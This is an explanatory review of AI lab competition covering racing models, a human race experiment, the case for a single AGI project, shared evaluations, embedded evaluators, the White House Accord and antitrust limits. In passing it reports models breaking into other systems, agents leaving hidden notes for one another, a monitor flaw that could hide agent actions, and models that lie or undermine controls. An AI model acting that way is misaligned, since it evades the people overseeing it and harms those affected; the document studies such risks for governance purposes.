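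Total risk still rises in all of Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, though Gan has no general proof that it always does. Four labs would each have to cut their hazard by a quarter to match the total for three, and a drop in the hurdle from 8.3% to 8.0% gives them little reason to do that. The truth probably lies between the two versions. Labs use similar methods and may share flaws, but each also makes its own mistakes, as the separate incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed.

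In this version, a lab that could lose the prize to rivals is much less careful than a lab with no rivals. Beyond three, another rival may change each lab's behaviour very little but still increase the danger for everyone.

### If every finding is public

The incentive to race disappears if every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. All the labs then reach each level of capability at the same time, so none can improve its chance of winning the prize by hurrying. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward and adds to their shared danger in the same proportion. When a lab considers its own contribution, it therefore weighs the full danger against the full benefit of arriving sooner, and the hurdle drops to r, the same as if all the labs had to delay together.

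With three labs, the average share of computing power spent on capability research falls from 50% to 0.06%. The figure is this extreme partly because of the model's assumptions. Labs in the model care about what they will own at the end, and Gan leaves out the income they earn from customers along the way. Investors would soon object if a real company almost stopped improving its products.

Gan calls this arrangement open source, but it goes further than releasing an AI model's weights, which doesn't reveal everything about how the lab trained it. Gan models catastrophe as a loss of control over AI and doesn't consider misuse by outsiders, so the result doesn't rebut the argument for keeping the first AI model with a new dangerous ability closed.

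Any gap in full publication would give labs some reason to hurry again. If a lab published its findings four months late, its head start would multiply its odds of beating an otherwise equal rival by about 1.35. Keeping research entirely secret would give it an even larger advantage. Published findings would also reach labs in other countries, which the model leaves out. Full publication is therefore mainly useful for testing the explanation that labs hurry because they can get ahead and because others bear part of the danger. When neither condition holds, they stop hurrying.

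### Limited resources and hidden capabilities

Gan assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power, so the industry grows with each one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Firms divide their share between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows them down. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, and the AI that eventually arrives is more dangerous. Despite their different assumptions, the two papers agree in their main cases about the effect of extra rivals.

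Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, beyond which firms race even though achieving their goal has a negative expected value. Dropping out protects a firm very little if a rival will create the same danger anyway. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI closer, but whether it makes that AI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

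In a third model, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. According to Gan, the firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back.

That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance makes a race safer. Their model differs because teams choose only once and have no agreement to protect. Firms that compete repeatedly can each hold back as long as the others do, but only if they would notice a rival speeding up. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The gap between internal and public models is therefore a problem for labs that want to restrain each other, even if it also keeps a lagging lab from knowing how far behind it is.

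### When firms wait for each other

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release an AI product now or wait one period and test it. If the product is unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm. Releasing it reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it. Testing is less conclusive, unless the test is perfect. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows later.

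Suppose two firms' products rely on the same technology, which has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the whole market, an unsafe one costs it 5, and a perfect test is available. A firm that releases alone now expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. If both firms wait, test and release only a safe product, each expects 0.4. But if the first firm to release keeps 80% of the market, a firm that releases early while its rival waits expects 0.44, and the rival expects 0.16. If both release early, each expects 0.3. Each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and expect less than if they had both waited.

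Firms are more likely to race to release early when being first brings a larger advantage and when their products are more alike. Similarity matters because releasing early only benefits a firm if its rival would otherwise have a safe product of its own to sell. In some cases a firm releases early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out.

If there is no test, the chance of danger rises to 25% and the first firm keeps only 60% of the market, a firm that releases alone can expect to lose 0.05. If it waits while its rival releases, it learns whether the technology is safe without risking a loss, and can expect to gain 0.3. So both wait, each hoping the other will take the risk, and neither ever releases, although each could expect to gain 0.125 if they released together.

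Here "too slow" means slower than would maximize the firms' combined profit. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe product would do great harm to society, it is generally best for everyone if neither firm releases early. Their model also depends on a firm being able to withdraw a bad product, which is impossible once an AI model's weights have been released openly. The model includes only two firms, so it compares rivalry with cooperation but can't be used to predict what a third or fourth firm would change.

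AI labs seem to have a stronger incentive to go early than to wait. They use similar methods, and several have released competing AI models within days of each other. But a lab that lets a rival try out a risky new kind of product first, and learns from the rival's mistakes, would be much like the waiting firm in this model.

### An experiment with human players

The models assume that labs calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

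Each player acted as a company racing one rival. In every round, both chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and usually earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

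Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

After the first round, players chose the unsafe option in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected a player's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't. They added the 10% group later, and its difference from the others was small to moderate, at about a third of a standard deviation.

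The rules help explain why even a 90% maximum risk put few players off. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe finishes level and earns 59 points. A player who makes a single unsafe move finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points. Players were tempted because a tiny lead was worth so much, and the same incentive drives the race in Gan's model.

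The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after a rival had done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high as after a rival's safe move, which would raise a 45% chance of an unsafe move to about 66%. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals allows for a similar response.

Some of this pattern may arise because some pairs were generally more prone to unsafe play than others. Another analysis, planned in advance, accounted for this. Among players whose own last move had been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were then only about a third higher after a rival's unsafe move, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Players' choices also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, so the study can't show that one move caused the next.

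The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and in only one of the versions that Fernández Domingos and Han tested. But players who had just made an unsafe move were somewhat more likely to make another if they were in the lead. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

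Players in a 20-minute game are a limited guide to how companies behave. They couldn't talk to their rival, make an agreement or hire someone to check it, and they had only a few pounds at stake. A company has a board, lawyers, regulators and a reputation that will outlast any one race, all of which could make it more careful. On the other hand, players who took risks could hurt only themselves. A lab that causes a catastrophe harms everyone else too, which gives it less reason for caution than the players had.

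Every race in the experiment also had two players. The results suggest that people may respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, but they can't show whether having more rivals would make anyone less careful. To test that, researchers would have to run the same race with different numbers of players.

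## Is one leading lab safer than several?

If labs take less care when they have more rivals, as most of the racing models suggest, the simplest remedy would be to have only one lab. Most of the published debate is about merging the American or Western labs into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress urged an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it might be better if a government built AGI, though he thinks this unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

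Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that the state should take over the companies, while the R Street Institute argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it should stay out. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), Kalash considers outright seizure unlikely and expects state influence to grow through shares, contracts and vetoes. A government could gain that influence over several labs without merging them.

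*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, sets out the arguments for and against merging Western AGI projects into one. Forethought thinks nobody should be confident that a merger would help, and guesses, with great uncertainty, that it would do more harm than good. In an online discussion of the note, one of its defenders explained that "one project" means that only one organisation does pre-training, the first stage of training. Several labs that need a regulator's permission to train would still count as several projects.

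### The case for one project

If a country has only one leading lab, that lab can test for another month without falling behind a domestic rival. Forethought accepts this but expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside a single project could still compete and a government could restrain separate labs through regulation. Such regulation has been slow to arrive. Nearly two years after Forethought published its note in December 2024, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was still proposing a law to limit the pace of AI.

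A merger might also leave fewer chances for something to go wrong. One participant in the discussion compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous systems, where a single dangerous one could cause a catastrophe. If each project drew once, with an independent 5% risk, the total risk would be 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six, even if none of them hurried.

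This is an analogy, and the risk depends on more than the number of labs. A single project that builds six generations of models also draws six times, while three labs that use the same methods may mostly succeed or fail together. Defenders of having several projects reply that each one is also another attempt to make AI safe. One lab could find a solution, or prove that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, and so change how every other lab behaves. One defender thinks this benefit outweighs the danger for now, but that this could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. Much depends on whether safe systems could contain a dangerous one, and nobody has good evidence about that yet.

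Fewer labs also mean fewer places from which someone can steal a model. The participant who described the urn gives another example, with invented numbers. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project. With three labs, they have to divide their effort and their chance against each falls to 33%, but they still have a 70% chance of stealing a model from at least one. For three labs to be as secure as the single project, each would have to keep the thieves' chance down to about 21%.

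Forethought replies that a merged project would attract more determined attacks, and sooner. It could also have more to protect, since three labs with 100 employees each might become a project with 1,000 if the government spent heavily on it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found that, without government help, private companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. But a government could help several labs, and one of the note's defenders expects the US government could protect between two and five. If so, the risk of theft is a reason for the government to help with security, but only a weak reason for a merger.

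### What a merger would cost

Forethought objects mainly that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any single lab, and no competitor would have the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else might have access only to much weaker ones. In the worst case, a small group could seize permanent control, for example by training the systems to be secretly loyal to the group.

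A private company is easier to stop than a government-led project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a company is less likely to become a world government in practice, because the company's own government has far more force and can take it over. In June 2026, a single government directive made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5. Customers could use other labs' models while it was unavailable, which they couldn't have done if there had been only one project.

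Supporters of a merger can answer that good design would limit the project's power. Forethought itself describes a project that does only pre-training and safety testing, and shares its models with private companies that adapt and compete to sell them. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no side on whether to merge, proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to block the training of a new model. She would also let staff raise objections anonymously through a process that must resolve them.

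A government can later abolish such rules, and Forethought says it has seen no plan that comes close to stopping a very powerful project from ignoring them. But it accepts that a merger would add less danger if a few companies were going to hold most of the power anyway. Both sides are reasoning from how institutions usually behave, since no AI project has yet had this much power.

There is better evidence that a merger would remove a useful outside comparison. Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In a merged project, no rival's disclosure would have prompted that search.

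Auditors could do some of this work. Hastings-Woodhouse wants internal auditors, and a team to monitor risks that is separate from the people who manage them. She would also give each approach to safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed. One mistaken idea would then be less likely to shape the whole project, although the teams would still work on the same models under the same leaders.

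Labs with rivals also have a reason to publish their safety work, because each wants to look more responsible than the others. Zvi Mowshowitz says that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often reveal embarrassing or very alarming information. A single project would have no competitor to outshine. The law could require it to publish similar reports, but a government could classify its findings.

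A merger might also provoke foreign rivals. Forethought expects that China would respond to an American merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that the case for racing assumes another country is racing too or soon will be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

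China's response might depend on why the labs merged. A participant in the discussion points out that a government could create the project to make AI safe rather than to beat China. Forethought also concedes that China may lack the computing power to keep up, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead. These predictions rely on judgement and on comparisons with past arms races. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

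### The number of labs and the length of the lead

Whether having fewer labs gives the leader a longer lead depends on which labs disappear. On Epoch AI's scores from June 2026, OpenAI was about a week ahead of Anthropic. If OpenAI had merged with Google, its lead would still have been about a week. If it had merged with Anthropic instead, it would have led Google by more than five months. If all the American labs that Epoch AI listed had merged, they would have led Alibaba by almost seven months, before counting any gain from pooling their computing power.

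In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, if teams know one another's capabilities, adding teams increases the danger only because it usually shrinks the leader's lead.

Suppose a careful lab has finished a model and wants three more months of testing, while its rivals continue at their current pace. The table shows what the lab can do with a lead of one month or one year.

| Leading group | Lead of one month | Lead of one year |
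|---|---|---|
| Two labs | Waiting alone puts it two months behind, but it needs only one rival's agreement to wait without losing its place. | It can wait alone and still be nine months ahead. |
| Six labs | Waiting alone could put it behind five rivals, and an agreement with one of them would change little. | It can wait alone and still be nine months ahead, but the five followers may race one another. |

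A leading lab with a short lead can still monitor its model and release it in stages, but a long delay risks losing that lead unless its rivals wait too. The number of labs then matters a great deal, because every additional lab must also agree to wait. The number also matters when the lead is long, because having more followers makes it more likely that one will release a similar system carelessly once it catches up.

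A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work such as testing. Forethought warns that if a government created a project to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment might become politically harder, even if the country had a bigger lead. A long lead also gives the leader power, so Forethought suggests requiring the leading lab to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would limit the lab's lead, but also leave it less time for testing.

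A merged project might not keep its lead either, because bureaucracy could slow it down. Participants in the discussion disagree about what history shows. The Manhattan Project was fast, but almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before, so it didn't replace competing projects. Nuclear fusion research did start with many projects, and one participant says progress became very slow after governments centralised it. Another blames the poor materials and electronics of the time. A slower project could even be safer if safety researchers used the extra time well.

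One writer who had argued for having several projects rather than one grew more worried about racing, and later wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six. Two labs can still check and learn from each other, and only two parties have to reach an agreement. The choice of two is a personal judgement, and no study has tested it.

### The race to the top

Competition can also push labs to be more careful, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". A lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and the practice attracts job applicants and sometimes customers or favourable press, so other labs adopt it to avoid losing out. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. As evidence, he says that new employees' feedback to the companies they turned down works "almost without fail". But he is describing recruitment at his own company,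 Anthropic, and he doesn't say which practices rivals adopted this way. Thezvi worries that applicants may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what applicants want.

The clearest case of copying came in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI followed Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly as much access as an employee. A White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. But according to thezvi, neither lab has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

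Safety frameworks have spread too. Early in the discussion of Forethought's note, one participant listed Meta and xAI among the developers without a framework. The participant saw pressure on labs to publish some kind of framework, but no race to write a good one. By September 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that every frontier company had one, including xAI, though they did not always clearly define the capabilities that would trigger a response. Companies also differed on when to repeat their tests. By her account, OpenAI was to do so whenever effective computing power doubled, Anthropic when it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind when it grew sixfold. The frameworks may have spread because labs copied one another, but also because labs expected laws such as California's.

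Labs can also copy weaker rules. Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause after OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote conditions about rivals into their own frameworks. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic copied them, but it fits a race to the bottom at least as well as the spread of frameworks fits a race to the top.

There is little evidence that customers reward safety. One participant in the discussion saw almost no reaction from customers when OpenAI's safety team disappeared, and admitted to switching to more capable models that lied. Anthropic even seems to have lost some business because of its safeguards. Customers have a selfish reason to avoid a model that might steal from them, but most would need a regulator or independent tester to tell them which models to trust.

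Amodei concedes a tension in his strategy. A leading lab has more influence over its rivals and can move them towards better practices, but by being ahead it also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, so it is hard to measure how much the company has sped it up.

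Thezvi objects that even the best current practices, including Anthropic's, are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic is making its rivals hurry, and its precautions won't be enough even if those rivals copy them faithfully. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small, in which case good practices would be well worth spreading. The two disagree mainly about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. Anthropic has written that the difficulty could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible" (quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse).

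## What can rival labs do together, and what stops them?

A lab that copies a good practice from a rival can drop it when it becomes burdensome. An agreement gives each lab some assurance that the others will accept the same burden. Warning each other about new attacks is the easiest thing to agree on, because labs lose little by doing it. It is much harder for a lab to open its research to outsiders or promise to help a rival win.

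### Sharing incidents and safety methods

Labs share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It pays for outside safety research through a fund that began with $10 million, and in March 2025 it announced that members would share information voluntarily. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how the sharing works are public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has prevented anything. Felstead's list of members includes neither xAI nor any Chinese developer.

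Public disclosure has a clearer record. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models because OpenAI had told the public about the Hugging Face attack. Labs could also share near misses, as Felstead suggests. If OpenAI had told other labs in May 2026 that its agents were leaving notes for one another, Anthropic might have started its search about two months earlier. But the OpenAI leaders who restarted cyber testing in July still didn't know about the notes, so they couldn't have warned other labs.

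Some safety methods are easier to share than others. A lab reveals little by explaining how it reports incidents or assesses risk, but details of its security or training methods could help thieves and competitors. Cybersecurity companies deal with this by publishing general advice and sharing the details only within small groups.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. The main benefit was that each lab learned how its models did on tests it had not designed. But the results came too late to affect the release of these models, which customers were already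 using, and the tests did not cover unreleased models.

A lab may give a neutral tester access that it would not give a rival. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The pilot was broader than the 2025 exchange and covered the systems that matter most for internal deployment. But it lasted only a month and ended in mid-March, two months before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another.

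### Common standards and the White House Accord

Common standards could let outsiders compare one lab's results with another's. Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for the industry. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis also endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day it appeared, though he said the details still needed work. Any standards body would have to settle who writes the tests, who may see the results and what happens to a lab that fails.

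The closest thing to a common standard so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the four commitments:

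- Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and oversees the repairs.

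The accord has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four commitments limits how fast a company develops its models.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set the first dates, according to a White House statement reported by the broadcaster CNA.

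| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety; announced a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls in place; held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but some are weaker than others. The companies agreed to hire auditors but said only that they "will aim to" have the board committees meet. Each company also chooses its own auditor, so all six could meet every deadline while applying different standards.

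A company that misses a deadline breaks a public promise without breaking the law, but it can still face legal action over what its models do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

### Evaluators inside the labs

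Outsiders used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the lab's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an evaluator has to be inside the lab to check whether its monitors cover every internal use.

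On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, starting with embedded evaluators. He committed Anthropic to giving an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Banking regulators similarly place examiners inside large banks. The next two steps are agreements among labs in democratic countries and then among governments. Both depend on the first step because, without the evaluators, a lab that agreed to slow down would have to take its rivals' word that they had slowed down too.

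Altman called employee-like access for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

OpenAI had already held a trial of outside review. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine the system that monitors its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden many of an agent's actions from the monitor. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. The trial helped OpenAI much more than it helped outsiders trying to judge the company. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive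 material. The evaluators had no independent right to reveal any such removals.

#### What Anthropic has given

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

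Publication rights were hard to agree on. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the top one. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

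The six-person METR team may be too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of established practice. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

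A much bigger team would still have to be selective. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of incidents in 2026. Six people each reading 50 a day, with no days off, would need more than 4,000 years to read them all. Embedded evaluators therefore have to rely on samples and automated searches, some of which the lab may have built. Evaluators are probably most useful for checking whether those searches work and whether staff act on the results.

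#### What OpenAI has given

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. A second assessment will cover the monitors.
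- Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives its terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
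|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with a few exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others |
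| Publishing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's evaluators have a very narrow scope, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides.

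Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an employee might be the first to tell an evaluator about a decision like the one in June 2026 to let a run continue after an alert. If OpenAI refused to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the evaluation's conclusions, but readers might never learn what had happened.

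Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the promise. The criticism seems right, because evaluators who can talk only to approved staff and can't read the company's messages don't have ordinary employee access. Anthropic has come much closer to providing that access, although its exclusion of model architecture is significant.

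Both labs also choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who hopes for more work from a lab, or for a job there, has a reason to be lenient. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially, but a lab that wanted a more lenient evaluator could still pick one.

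### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for this.

Such a promise could make a race safer, but only if the teams believe it. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take fewer risks when losing is less bad for them, and losing is less bad for a team that expects to join the winner.

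OpenAI's Charter still included the promise to help a rival when Felstead quoted it in 2025. OpenAI is not known to have acted on it, and was still competing with Anthropic for first place in late 2026. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values and safety record were good enough and whether the rival was close to AGI, and there is no agreed test for AGI. The promise also assumes that one project is clearly ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in mid-2026, so OpenAI had no obvious duty to help Anthropic.

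OpenAI would find the promise hard to keep even if it wanted to. It would have to abandon products that pay for its research and explain the decision to investors, to whom its directors may have legal duties. A competition authority would also ask why the industry's two strongest companies had stopped competing.

### Secrets, distrust and useful safety research

Information that helps an evaluator judge a model's risk can also be a lab's most valuable trade secret. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic keeps its models' architecture from METR because METR's staff may also work with other companies, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they are really necessary for a risk assessment. METR's team at Anthropic also keeps its work from METR's other researchers, including those on other projects with Anthropic.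 This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to compare its findings at Anthropic with those at OpenAI, and such comparisons are one of the main benefits of having the same evaluator at both labs.

Labs also distrust each other's intentions. A lab that keeps its best model internal can appear to hold back while its research continues at full speed. Critics doubt that the labs mean what they say. After lab leaders endorsed a slower pace, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they only wanted favourable regulation. The dare is a fair test of whether a lab will act alone, but a lab that won't could still sincerely want an agreement that bound everyone.

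Safety research can also improve a product, which gives labs a commercial reason to keep it to themselves. A method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes the model more reliable for customers, so sharing the method helps rivals sell a better model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is another example, because a tool that finds faults in a training run can improve both safety and performance. Tests for dangerous abilities may even draw a rival's attention to an ability it can sell. Sharing such work could therefore speed up the whole field.

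### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as a cartel's agreement to produce less so that its members can charge more. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint commitment to slow the growth of AI capabilities could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

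Labs that make an agreement for safety reasons may still break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this justification.

Antitrust law treats sharing technical information differently from sharing business plans. If one lab tells another about a jailbreak and how to block it, both can still decide for themselves what to release and when. In 2014 the two federal competition authorities, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace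 of development, models' capabilities or release dates.

Suppose three labs agree not to release a new model before March. Customers lose a choice that competition would have given them, and the agreement looks like a restriction of output. The labs would face much less antitrust risk if they developed a common test and each decided for itself how to use the results. A rule requiring eight weeks of testing for every model would fall in between, because it concerns safety but also sets the earliest date anyone can sell.

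This distinction helps explain why the labs disagree about whether they need new law. Amodei wants the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and his plan includes limits on the rate of progress. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. Both could be right, since the conversations Lehane described may not have covered the pace of progress.

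Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, much more than a narrow waiver for conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption from competition law at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request a ruse.

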